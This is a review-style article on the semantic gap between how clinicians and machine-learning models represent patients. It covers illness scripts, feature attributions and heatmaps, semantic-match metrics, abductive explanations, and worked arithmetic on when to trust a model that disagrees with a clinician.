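# The semantic gap between clinicians' mental models and machine-learning systems

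## How clinicians and models represent the same patient

The semantic gap is the difference between what a machine-learning model's internal quantities encode and what the same case means to the person using the model. In medicine, that person is usually a doctor or nurse, and the model has learned from past patients' records or images to predict something about a new patient, such as a diagnosis or a complication after surgery. Clinicians think about a patient in terms of findings, diseases and causes. The model works with pixels, summary statistics or long lists of numbers, and a given number may not correspond to anything a clinician could name. This mismatch becomes a practical problem when a prediction surprises the clinician, who must decide whether to doubt the model or their own diagnosis without common terms for comparing the two. Social workers who use risk scores to screen reports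 of child neglect face a similar problem.

### Where the term comes from

The standard definition of the semantic gap comes from image retrieval, the branch of computer science concerned with finding pictures in large collections. Content-based retrieval searches by the pictures themselves, often with an example picture as the query, instead of by captions. In December 2000 Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed 200 references in this field in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, and attributed most of the disappointments with early systems to a failure to recognise the semantic gap. They defined it as the "lack of coincidence" between what a program can extract from a picture and what the picture means to a particular user in a particular situation. In one of their examples, a program separates outdoor photographs from other images by checking for certain shades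 of blue in the upper part of the frame. The check works because the sky is blue, but nothing in the program represents sky, so a photograph of a blue ceiling might well pass.

Smeulders and colleagues expected the gap to be smaller in narrow domains, where the subject and the recording conditions vary little. Chest X-rays are much alike, but a shadow of a few pixels can matter more than the rest of the image. *Dual-Force ISOMAP*, an article on image search in radiology, describes it as common for medical images that look alike to mean different things, and for images with the same meaning to look different.

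Programmers of the early systems chose the features by hand, mostly colour, texture and shape. Deep neural networks, which learn their own features from examples, have since taken over much of that work, but the gap remains. *CBIR and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) still listed it among the field's challenges after two decades and at least two technical revolutions. In *Mind the gap*, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) write that in radiology, learned features are closer to clinical meaning than handmade ones and have markedly improved search results. But a radiologist sees a "spiculated mass" (a lump with spikes radiating from its edge, which raises the suspicion of cancer), while the software represents the image as shapes, textures and intensities.

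### How clinicians hold a case in mind

In the 1970s psychologists began to study diagnosis by having doctors think aloud while they examined people playing patients. The doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter and then gathered information to confirm or refute them, according to Schmidt and Mamede (2020) in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, describe this as a guided search in which the doctor looks for further findings that should be present if a hypothesis is true. Pathologists grading a prostate biopsy work this way, according to Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*. They start from one grade of severity, compare it with the neighbouring grades and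 weigh the evidence in the tissue for each. One pathologist described always wanting a "safety net", a check on what else the sample could look like.

But medical students turned out to use the same method, so it could not explain why experts did better. The experts had better hypotheses. Success on one case also did not predict success on the next, even within a single specialty. Researchers therefore shifted their attention from how doctors reason to what they know and how they store that knowledge.

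One influential account of how clinicians represent patients is the illness script, a concept that *Management reasoning scripts* dates to 1984. A script combines the conditions that make a disease likely, what goes wrong in the body, and the resulting symptoms and signs. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, give the example of a young woman who comes in clutching the left side of her head and says that the pain started slowly. These cues activate the doctor's migraine script before any deliberate thought, so the doctor expects severe, pulsing pain and sensitivity to light. If her answers fit, the doctor may assume other items on the script, such as relief from sleep, without asking. A fever would surprise the doctor, activate a competing script for brain abscess, and require a return to slower, more laborious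 reasoning.

Expert knowledge is also compressed. In one study, students explained a case of an infected heart valve and sepsis (the body's response to an infection injuring its own tissues) step by step, from a contaminated syringe to the symptoms. Experts used the word "sepsis" for much of that chain. Schmidt and Mamede add that experts still have the underlying biological knowledge and draw on it without realizing it.

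Doctors can diagnose a familiar illness very quickly. In studies that Schmidt and Mamede cite, radiologists detected abnormalities in images with around 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds. *Transforming clinical reasoning* ranks pattern recognition as the strategy that experienced practitioners use most. The pattern may be a general prototype of the disease or the memory of one particular patient. Memories of particular patients can mislead doctors. In one experiment, an irrelevant resemblance in the patient's occupation affected the diagnosis. Elstein and Schwarz reconcile the competing theories by proposing that doctors recognise easy cases but generate and test hypotheses for hard ones, and that which cases are hard depends on the doctor.

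Bayes's theorem is probability theory's standard for revising a diagnosis. The odds of disease after a new piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. If one in ten patients with a certain complaint has the disease, the odds are 1 to 9, and a test result with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises them to 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%. Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably only a minority of clinicians reasoned this way in daily practice, and in case discussions doctors tend to shift their opinion less than the theorem requires. So a model that outputs "34% risk" presents its result in a form that many of its users do not reason in.

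### How models hold the same case

A feature is a quantity that a model uses. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes low-level features, which are the individual entries in a model's input, from high-level features, which are patterns across groups of entries. A blood pressure in a table and a single pixel of a brain scan are both low-level features. A haemorrhage on that scan is high-level because no single pixel contains it and it covers different pixels in every patient. Cinà and colleagues point out that most entries in a table have a meaning on their own, unlike individual pixels.

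Medical records usually need more preparation than images before a model can use them. A monitor may record hundreds of heart-rate readings during an operation, and engineers commonly reduce them to a few summary numbers, a step called feature engineering. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives as typical examples the mean, the standard deviation (how widely the readings scatter around the mean) and the slope of a straight line through the readings. Although these features have exact definitions, Cheng and colleagues, who worked with six clinicians from a children's hospital, concluded that users are almost certainly unfamiliar with them and may struggle to judge what a "high" slope indicates.

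Neural networks compress each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, with cases the network treats as similar placed close together. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) gave two image networks CT and MRI slices of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or just over a million grey values each. BiomedParse turned each slice into 1,536 numbers, and DINOv3 turned it into 1,024. A radiologist cannot tell what a given number in these embeddings measures, although researchers now use sparse autoencoders, another kind of neural network, to extract more readable features from them.

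Cai and colleagues note that relative positions in an embedding can encode high-level concepts that nobody taught the network. In word embeddings, for example, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the step from "woman" to "man". But one set of distances has to serve every purpose. Two scans may be alike in the shape of a tumour, which matters for diagnosis, or in how the tumour has changed over time, which matters for judging a treatment. Spada and colleagues object that current search systems merge these kinds of similarity into a single measure.

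### Five heart-rate readings

Suppose a patient is recovering from an operation and the monitor shows successive heart rates of 120, 124, 131, 139 and 146 beats per minute. A clinician sees a climbing heart rate and may suspect bleeding, because the heart beats faster to make up for lost blood. The clinician might then check the wound, the drains and the blood pressure. Pain or fever could also explain the rise, and the same checks help to tell these causes apart.

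A model with engineered features represents the patient as "mean 132, standard deviation 9.5, slope 6.7 per reading". The mean is the sum of the five readings, 660, divided by 5. The readings differ from the mean by 12, 8, 1, 7 and 14. The squares of these differences average 90.8, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 9.5. For the slope, the readings are numbered from −2 to 2. Multiplying each reading by its number and adding the results gives 67, and dividing by 10, the sum of the squared numbers, gives 6.7.

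If the readings are reversed, so that the heart rate falls from 146 to 120, the mean is still 132 and the standard deviation is still 9.5. Two of the three features are identical for a patient who may be bleeding and for one who is settling down, and only the sign of the slope separates them. Together, though, the three features keep most of what the clinician saw on the monitor in this case. A perfectly steady climb of 6.7 per reading would have a standard deviation of about 9.5, so a statistician could reconstruct something close to the original trace from the summary. The features do not include a name that would connect the pattern to bleeding. A neural network that took in the readings directly would instead produce an embedding, whose numbers would have no short formula to look up.

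### Three gaps under one name

People use "semantic gap" for at least three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Clinicians and models sometimes work from different information. *Two Case Studies of Experience Prototyping Machine Learning Systems in the Wild* (2019) covers a decision tool that predicted how long patients would survive with an implanted heart pump. Physicians who saw cases only as data called the data a surrogate for the patient and said they needed to see and talk to the patient. Social workers would not comment on people they had never met. In image search, Smeulders and colleagues used a separate term, "sensory gap", for the related difference between an object in the world and what a recording of it preserves. A model may also use information the clinician hasn't seen, such as hundreds of features drawn from a long record. One clinician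 who worked with Cheng and colleagues estimated that tracing a feature back to the original entries by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

A clinician and a model may also have the same information in different vocabularies, as with the slope of 6.7 and the spiculated mass. Even when the output is put into clinical terms, clinicians can interpret it differently. All the participants in the heart-pump study saw the same two invented cases with the same survival predictions. Some took a prediction to mean that a pump would be futile, while others took it as a reason to implant one immediately, before the patient got worse.

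Clinicians and models also differ in how they get from input to conclusion. *When Performance is not Enough* (2022) makes the usual contrast between models, which may learn new or different correlations, and physicians, who can reason about causes. The contrast is fair but easy to overstate, because illness scripts contain little causal detail, and a doctor who recognises a migraine at a glance is matching patterns, as a model does. But the doctor can go back to the mechanism when something does not fit. A clinician who suspects bleeding can check whether the blood pressure is falling too, because blood loss would explain both. A model may have learned only that patients with steep slopes did badly in the training data.

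For the patient with the rising heart rate, a display that replaced "slope 6.7" with "heart rate climbing" would close the gap in vocabulary. But the model would still have no record that a nurse has just found the wound dressing soaked with blood, and its prediction would still not depend on bleeding.

### Two mental models, and what explanations do to them

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, draw on research about teams that separates people's mental models of the task from their mental models of the equipment. A clinician reading a prediction needs both a mental model of the patient's illness (the task) and one of the AI system (the equipment), including what data the system uses and where it tends to fail. Either model can be wrong when the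 other is right. A surprising prediction might mean that the clinician has misread the patient or that the system has made a mistake, and the clinician needs a decent mental model of the system to judge which is more likely.

Developers try to improve that second picture with explanations, most commonly feature attribution, which divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 34% risk of complications when its average prediction is 10%. An attribution might assign 15 of the extra 24 percentage points to the slope of the heart rate, 6 to its mean and 3 to the patient's age. SHAP, a widely used method, computes these shares with a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. For an image, the attribution is a heatmap that colours the regions that influenced the prediction. According to Cheng and colleagues, attributions appeal to clinicians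 because they can compare the basis for the model's prediction with their own judgement, especially when the two disagree.

Trust is a person's willingness to act on a model's output without reworking the case, and reliance is the behavior that follows. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, whereas deference means following it either way. More trust is therefore an improvement only if the model is accurate enough to justify it.

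People can misjudge how much they rely on software. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians label medical terms in patient notes for about eight hours each, with software suggesting the labels. They measured trust by counting how often the clinicians searched beyond the suggestions. The clinicians generally noticed when a list of suggestions was inadequate. But when the software filled in whole annotations in advance, they added fewer of their own, and in exit surveys they still thought they had been thorough. Explanations have not reliably solved the problem. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of explanations and similar aids on reliance as often mixed and inconsistent across studies.

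Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's expectations and discount what doesn't, can distort a clinician's mental models of both the patient and the AI system. Clinicians may forget facts that contradict a favoured diagnosis, though Elstein and Schwarz caution that nobody has established how common such errors are and that expert reasoning is very probably right in most cases. The evidence for this bias with AI systems was thin in 2023. Cinà and colleagues cited a field experiment on risk assessment and two studies in the real estate industry, all of which found it in people using predictions that came with explanations.

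Their medical example is hypothetical. A clinician uses AI to diagnose metabolic disorders from images, and the heatmaps highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. Because fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, the clinician concludes that the model has learned to detect it, and trusts the model more. The clinician understands the disease but is guessing about the model, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, not what the model detected there. The colour over the liver might reflect fat, the outline of the organ, or an artefact of the scanner. A semantic match exists when an explanation has a defined meaning and the user reads it with that meaning. Only a test for such a match could justify the clinician's reading of the heatmap.

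## Testing whether an explanation means what it seems to mean

The best-known example of a heatmap that seems to mean more than it does is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which shows a photograph of a dog beside two heatmaps from an image classifier. One heatmap shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the classifier had found the dog's snout and paw and used them sensibly, but the second highlights nearly the same areas as evidence for a flute. A heatmap leaves out what the classifier did with those pixels, which must be what made it prefer one label to the other.

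Rudin points out that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, so they can look alike for every label, even when the model is always wrong. Researchers often publish heatmaps for the correct label only, which hides the problem. A heatmap that highlights one lung as evidence for "pneumonia" would be more convincing if the heatmap for "collapsed lung" looked different.

A heatmap over the wrong region can be strong evidence against a model, but one over the right region is only weak evidence for it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. In a test on 60 photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Explanations of single predictions helped graduate students with some training in machine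 learning to spot the fault, though the sample was small. No sound method of recognising a wolf relies on snow alone, but both sound and unsound methods could rely on the pixels of the animal.

People do not consider that asymmetry when they read heatmaps. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of explanations for language models' answers, uses the term "explanation confirmation bias" for judging an explanation by whether it matches one's expectations. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves. Before the study began, they rated a heatmap over a text as good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and felt disappointed and frustrated when it didn't. By that standard, an explanation that correctly showed a model's bad reasoning would be rated poorly.

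Expectations can affect decisions too. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model that predicted each candidate's risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they already held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues think this feature drew the counsellors' attention away from other relevant ones.

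### Semantic match

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, set out the conditions for a semantic match in a diagram with a machine side and a human side. The machine side contains an explanation, such as a heatmap, and its meaning, which is the set of cases in which the model produces that explanation. The human side contains the words a person uses to translate the heatmap, such as "dog's head", and the set of cases those words fit. There is a semantic match if the two sets are the same or very nearly the same. In mathematical terms, the diagram then commutes, meaning that both routes through it lead to the same place.

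The match fails if a quite different picture produces the same heatmap. It also fails for the husky, where each case pairs a photograph with a predicted label. Pairing the dog photograph with "flute" produces the same heatmap, although nobody would cite a dog's head as grounds for that label.

To check a translation, a researcher tests whether every case with a similar explanation fits the translation, and whether every case that fits the translation produces a similar explanation. Suppose the researcher thinks that a heatmap highlights a dog's tail. The first test is to collect pictures with similar heatmaps and see whether tails are highlighted. The second is to collect pictures of animals with tails and compare their heatmaps with the original. The second set can include animals other than dogs, such as panthers, because a model may use the same pattern for more than one label.

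Cinà and colleagues defend feature attribution against critics who wanted to drop it from medicine altogether. They argue that most of the damaging examples involve images, and that the trouble arises because pixels have no meaning of their own. A systolic blood pressure of 180, by contrast, means something to a clinician even without the rest of the record. If an attribution method ranks systolic pressure as the largest contributor to a patient's risk, the clinician knows which measurement the ranking refers to and can dispute it, for instance because the pressure is a side effect of a drug that the clinician controls. The argument establishes only that the clinician and the explanation refer to the same thing; the size of the contribution may still be wrong.

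In 2023, Amsterdam University Medical Center was using a tool of this kind called Pacmed Critical. It predicts adverse outcomes after patients leave intensive care and lists the record features that contributed most to the prediction, with a colour showing whether each raised or lowered the risk. Cinà had an interest in the tool, as he listed Pacmed, the company behind it, as one of his affiliations.

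Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between images and records is blurry, because records contain high-level features too. Serum creatinine and eGFR both measure kidney function, and a pattern across them can indicate a stage of kidney damage, but an attribution assigns importance to each number separately and none to "kidney damage". In a series of heart rates, each reading is clear, but how they change over time is harder to grasp. A match also depends on the user, because someone without the right training may misread even a well-defined explanation.

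The same researchers still held this position in December 2025, in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). They compare confirmation bias with the misuse of p-values, which few people take as a reason to give up significance testing. Their main remedy is to train users properly. That seems reasonable for blood pressures, but there is no correct reading of a heatmap to teach until somebody has tested whether it means what it seems to mean.

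### Putting numbers on the match

*Semantic match* only sketched a procedure, which Cinà and colleagues turned into a measurement in the follow-up, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. The user first writes a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A defines the cases it covers and B describes what the explanation should look like in those cases. For a model that sorts road pictures into safe and dangerous, A might be "the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing" and B "at least 80% of the attribution falls on the zebra crossing".

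The first measure is validity, the proportion of cases satisfying A whose explanations satisfy B:

validity = P(B given A)

Validity depends on a sharp cutoff, so it treats an explanation that only just passes like one that passes easily. The second measure therefore looks at how far the explanations lie from one another. The user picks a reference case that satisfies the hypothesis, calculates the distance from its explanation to each of the others, and takes the median:

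median distance = median of d(explanation of case i, reference explanation)

A low median means the model's explanations are similar. The third measure is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen case that complies with the hypothesis lies closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

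The clinician in the earlier example believes that a model has learned to detect fatty liver. Suppose a radiologist has found fatty liver on ten scans and outlined the liver on each. A is "the scan shows fatty liver", and B is "at least 30% of the attribution falls inside the liver". The distance between two explanations is the difference, in percentage points, between their shares of attribution inside the liver. The table gives invented results for two models.

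| | Share of attribution inside the liver, ten scans (%) | Validity | Median distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20, 25, 50, 52, 54, 55, 56, 58, 60, 62 | 0.8 | 4 points | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 20, 25, 31, 35, 42, 55, 68, 79, 88, 97 | 0.8 | 24 points | 0.81 |

Eight of the ten scans reach 30% for each model, so both have a validity of 0.8. With the 55% scan as the reference, Model 1's distances are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 30 and 35. Their median is 4, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. Model 2's distances are 0, 13, 13, 20, 24, 24, 30, 33, 35 and 42, with a median of 24. To calculate the AUC, each of the eight complying scans is paired with each of the two others, making 16 pairs. The complying scan is closer to the reference in all 16 pairs for Model 1, giving an AUC of 1, and in 13 for Model 2, giving an AUC of 0.81.

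A little over half of Model 1's attribution falls on the liver in nearly every scan. Model 2's share ranges from a fifth to almost all, which suggests that its heatmaps reflect more than one thing. Raising B's cutoff from 30% to 50% would leave Model 1's validity at 0.8 but lower Model 2's to 0.5.

Even Model 1's figures would not show that the model detects fat. To find that out, a clinician would also need scans of lean livers. Suppose the hospital adds 90 of these, and a third model puts at least 30% of its attribution on the liver in all 100 scans. Its validity is 1.0, but only 10 of the 100 heatmaps over a liver come from a patient with fatty liver, and the model may be responding to the outline of the organ. Validity answers only one of the two original questions, and the other requires the reverse proportion, P(A given B). The follow-up mentions this proportion in a footnote as "sharpness",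 but uses median distance and AUC instead.

### What the experiments found

Cinà and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of data, none of them medical, with SHAP as the attribution method throughout.

The first was a synthetic table with three inputs, in which the third input determined whether the first pushed the outcome up or down. This interaction was the high-level feature to find. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, learned the task perfectly. The hypothesis was that the first input would get a positive share when it was negative and the third was 0. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was higher than expected, at 0.20, because it included the second input's share, which was irrelevant to the hypothesis. Excluding that share lowered the median distance to 0.09, but also lowered the AUC to 0.92. The user's definition of distance can change the result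 even in a simple problem.

The second experiment used computer-drawn pictures of four to nine squares and rectangles, one of them red. A neural network had to classify the red shape as big or small compared with the others. The right answer depended on the sizes of the red shape, the biggest shape and the smallest shape. The network classified 91.5% of the pictures correctly. The researchers tested several hypotheses about how much attribution fell on the red shape, including some whose reference cases gave it less than 5%. The median distances from the reference cases were typically around 6 percentage points, so the red shape received little of the attribution in most pictures. The relevant shapes together tended to receive less than half. Cinà and colleagues concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations.

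That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The researchers summed the absolute values of the attributions across pixels, so faint speckle over a large background could outweigh a strong signal on a small shape. The fault might be in the network or in the attributions.

The third experiment used 5,307 photographs and a network that decided, with 87.6% accuracy, whether each contained a vehicle. The median distance was about 45 percentage points both when the reference photographs had at least 90% of their attribution on the object and when they had less than 10% there, so a typical photograph had roughly half of its attribution on the object. Cinà and colleagues count this as desirable behaviour, and it is better than what they found for the shapes, but the husky heatmaps were also on the object.

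The most persuasive result comes from text, because the researchers knew in advance what the explanations should show. They trained two language models to find the answer to a question in a passage. One was trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, so it learned to look there. In this biased model, the first sentence received about half of the attribution or more, wherever the answer was, while in the other model it usually received between 10% and 20%. The median distances and AUCs distinguished the two models.

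### Labels and faithfulness

Someone has to label the pattern in the hypothesis. The shapes and photographs came with boxes drawn around each object, and software could easily separate the sentences, but in a hospital a radiologist would have to outline the fat or the haemorrhage on every test scan. Someone also has to think of the hypothesis, so nobody will test for a shortcut that nobody suspects. Cinà and colleagues list an automatic search for hypotheses as future work. Concept-based methods instead start with clinicians' own terms and look for them inside the model.

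The test also assumes that the attribution method's explanation is faithful to the model. If it isn't, even a perfect semantic match is no evidence of how the model works. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce its predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Everyone would understand that explanation in the same way, but it would be false about how the first model makes its predictions.

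Rudin argues for using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are tables of meaningful features. Cinà and colleagues agreed in 2025 that a simple, readable model should be the first choice whenever possible. They disagree with Rudin about what to do otherwise, because they regard unreliable explanations as a failure mode that users can learn to handle, like those of any other technology. Whether users can do so depends partly on whether they can tell when an explanation is unreliable.

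### When explanation methods disagree

One warning sign is that two attribution methods give different reasons for the same prediction, which happens often. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs' importance in the same order.

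The same paper argues that most of this disagreement doesn't show that any method is wrong, because the methods calculate different quantities. An attribution measures each input's contribution relative to a baseline case. One attribution might compare a patient with the average intensive-care patient and another with a healthy adult. The two could rank the inputs differently and both be correct. A conflict counts against one of the methods only when they share a baseline and all other settings, and approximation error doesn't explain the difference.

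This defence is sound, but it does not help a clinician who sees a ranked list and doesn't know which quantity it ranks. In semantic match terms, the list has no defined meaning for that reader. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also compared methods on identical copies of language models and found that their attributions still differed, so at least some of the differences come from biases in the methods rather than from the model.

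Explanation methods also perform poorly on medical material. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five methods to a language model that sorts medical abstracts into categories. SHAP and LIME agreed most, with an average score of 0.31, where 1 is complete agreement. In one example, the five methods had no word fragment in common. Agreement also fell when the model was less confident, so the explanations were least stable for the predictions that most needed checking. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists at marking the relevant region.

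Clinicians are fairly relaxed about such conflicts, at least when the prediction is right. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's early-warning score triggers an alarm. For each of two patients, the screen listed the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the other method did not list that sign. For the second, both methods listed the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

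The conflicts did not greatly concern the participants as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said accurate predictions increased trust more than accurate explanations did. One senior nurse would take any alarm seriously and then work out what was wrong with the patient, even if the explanation was "not that great". This attitude is sensible for an alert because twelve participants saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient, and examining the patient can answer questions the explanation leaves open.

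But twelve participants also said that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own mental model, and a neonatal specialist preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". These remarks could reflect confirmation bias, or they could reflect sound judgment, since an experienced doctor's expectations are often correct. We can't tell which from this study, because every alert in it was accurate, so nobody saw a false alarm with a plausible explanation. The participants were also talking about a desktop mock-up, and none of them had used AI-driven decision support at work. Rahman and colleagues call for research on predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

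### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Abductive explanations avoid the problem of faithfulness by giving a logical guarantee instead of scores for how much each input contributed to the prediction. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's input values that guarantees the model's prediction. Any other patient with those values gets the same prediction, whatever their other inputs are. The set is minimal because removing any value from it would break the guarantee.

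A model might predict a disease whenever a patient has at least two of fever, cough and rash. For a patient with fever and cough but no rash, the only abductive explanation is "fever and cough". A patient with all three symptoms has three explanations, one for each pair. If the symptoms were equally common, SHAP would give each an equal share of this second patient's prediction, which is fair but does not show that any two would have been enough.

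Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use this idea to test whether a model relies on critical symptoms, findings that are enough on their own for a clinician to make the diagnosis. The test sets the critical symptom aside and checks whether the patient's other values still force the same prediction. If they do, the model can reach the diagnosis without the symptom, and the test counts the case as misaligned. Suppose fever is critical in the invented disease. The patient with fever and cough passes because cough alone doesn't force the prediction, but the patient with all three symptoms fails because cough and rash together do.

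Sonna and Grastien applied the test to small models on two public datasets, after converting every input to a yes-or-no value. In data on 569 breast tumours, all the models classified every critical case correctly, but even the best was aligned in only about 14% of those cases. In data on 303 heart patients, the models again made no errors on critical cases, and were misaligned in under 6% to about 14% of them. Sonna and Grastien suggest, but did not test, that the heart models did better because their input cutoffs came from clinical knowledge, whereas the breast data used medians.

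However, these figures are weak evidence about clinicians, because no clinician chose the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien extracted them from the training data by looking for combinations of values that occurred only in positive cases. They also appear to have reversed the labels. They count 357 positive cases among the tumours, but the dataset contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. They count 165 positive heart patients, but *Heart Disease Databases* (Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues, 1988) records 164 patients without disease and 139 with it. A copy of the data that circulates online codes the healthy patients as 1. The extracted rules are also consistent with reversed labels. One rule treats a woman with typical angina and no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy, a type of X-ray imaging, as a certain case of heart disease, but most patients with no coloured vessels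 in the original records are healthy. The percentages therefore probably describe how the models identify benign tumours and healthy hearts.

The method would work with correct labels and with symptoms chosen by clinicians. Each input would still need to mean something on its own, because a set of several thousand pixels that guarantees the diagnosis would be as hard to read as a heatmap. The strict criterion is also questionable, because a model fails if it can reach the diagnosis without the critical symptom, even when its alternative reasoning is medically sound. A doctor who could diagnose a patient from either of two findings would fail as well. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser version, under which a correctly diagnosed case passes if at least one of its abductive explanations contains the critical symptom.

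## Why surprising predictions cost trust

When a prediction contradicts a clinician's conclusion, the model may be wrong, the clinician may be wrong, or the model may have used information the clinician hasn't seen, such as an old test result deep in a long record. The clinician should override the model in the first case, rethink the diagnosis in the second, and look up the missing information in the third. But "34% risk" looks the same in all three cases, and without a vocabulary shared with the model, the clinician can only weigh the model's overall track record against their own.

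### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a clinician answers a yes/no question correctly for 80 of every 100 patients and a model does so for 85. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the clinician is. Both are then right for 68 patients in every 100 (0.80 × 0.85) and both are wrong for 3 (0.20 × 0.15). Because the question has only two answers, they agree on all 71 of these patients, and the model is right for 68 of them, or 96%.

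The model and the clinician disagree about the other 29% of patients. Only the model is right for 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of patients, and only the clinician is right for 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%. So when they disagree, the model is right 17/29 = 59% of the time.

Some loss of trust is therefore correct, because a disagreement should lower the clinician's confidence in the prediction from 85% to 59%. But it should lower their confidence in their own answer even more, from 80% to 41%. Confirmation bias here means that the clinician becomes less confident in the prediction but not in their own answer.

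If the model is right 95% of the time, it alone is right about 19 patients and the clinician alone about 4, so it wins 83% of disagreements. The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds that the model is right in a disagreement = model's odds of being right ÷ clinician's odds of being right

For the first model, the odds are (85/15) ÷ (80/20) = 1.42, which is 59% again. The rule also applies to single patients, who may be much easier or harder to diagnose than average. If the clinician has good grounds for being 97% sure, the 85% model is right in only about 15% of disagreements. If the clinician is only 55% sure, the model is right in 82%. Both figures assume that the model is equally reliable for easy and hard patients.

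In practice, the errors of clinicians and models are seldom independent. A blurred scan is hard for both to read, and a model that learned from clinicians' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes too. The table shows how the results for 100 patients change as the number of shared errors grows, with the clinician's correct diagnoses fixed at 80.

| | Both right | Only model right | Only clinician right | Both wrong | Model right when they disagree | Model right when they agree |
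|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% model, independent errors | 68 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 59% | 96% |
| 85% model, some shared errors | 74 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 65% | 89% |
| 85% model, all its errors shared | 80 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 100% | 84% |
| 95% model, independent errors | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 83% | 99% |

When a clinician and a model make the same errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of the disagreements that remain. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

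A clinician who follows the 85% model in every disagreement is right for five more patients per 100 than when working alone, however many errors the clinician and the model share. A clinician who could always tell which side was right would be right for 97 patients per 100 in the first row, 12 more than the model, but only 6 more than the model in the second row. These differences are the most an explanation could add to accuracy.

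It is therefore reasonable for clinicians to distrust a surprising prediction if the model isn't clearly more accurate than they are for similar patients, or if they have unusually strong evidence, especially evidence the model lacks, such as the blood-soaked dressing in the earlier example. But an unsure clinician who has the same information as a clearly more accurate model and overrules it anyway loses the benefit of its accuracy.

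Clinicians often don't find out who was right, and may then judge the model by how often it agrees with them. By that measure, the model that is 85% accurate scores 71% and the model that is 95% accurate scores 77%. Both scores are below the clinician's actual accuracy of 80%, and the clinician would score 100% by the same measure.

### What clinicians say about surprises

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, to imagine surprising predictions. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed generally well but whom the software ranked as high risk.

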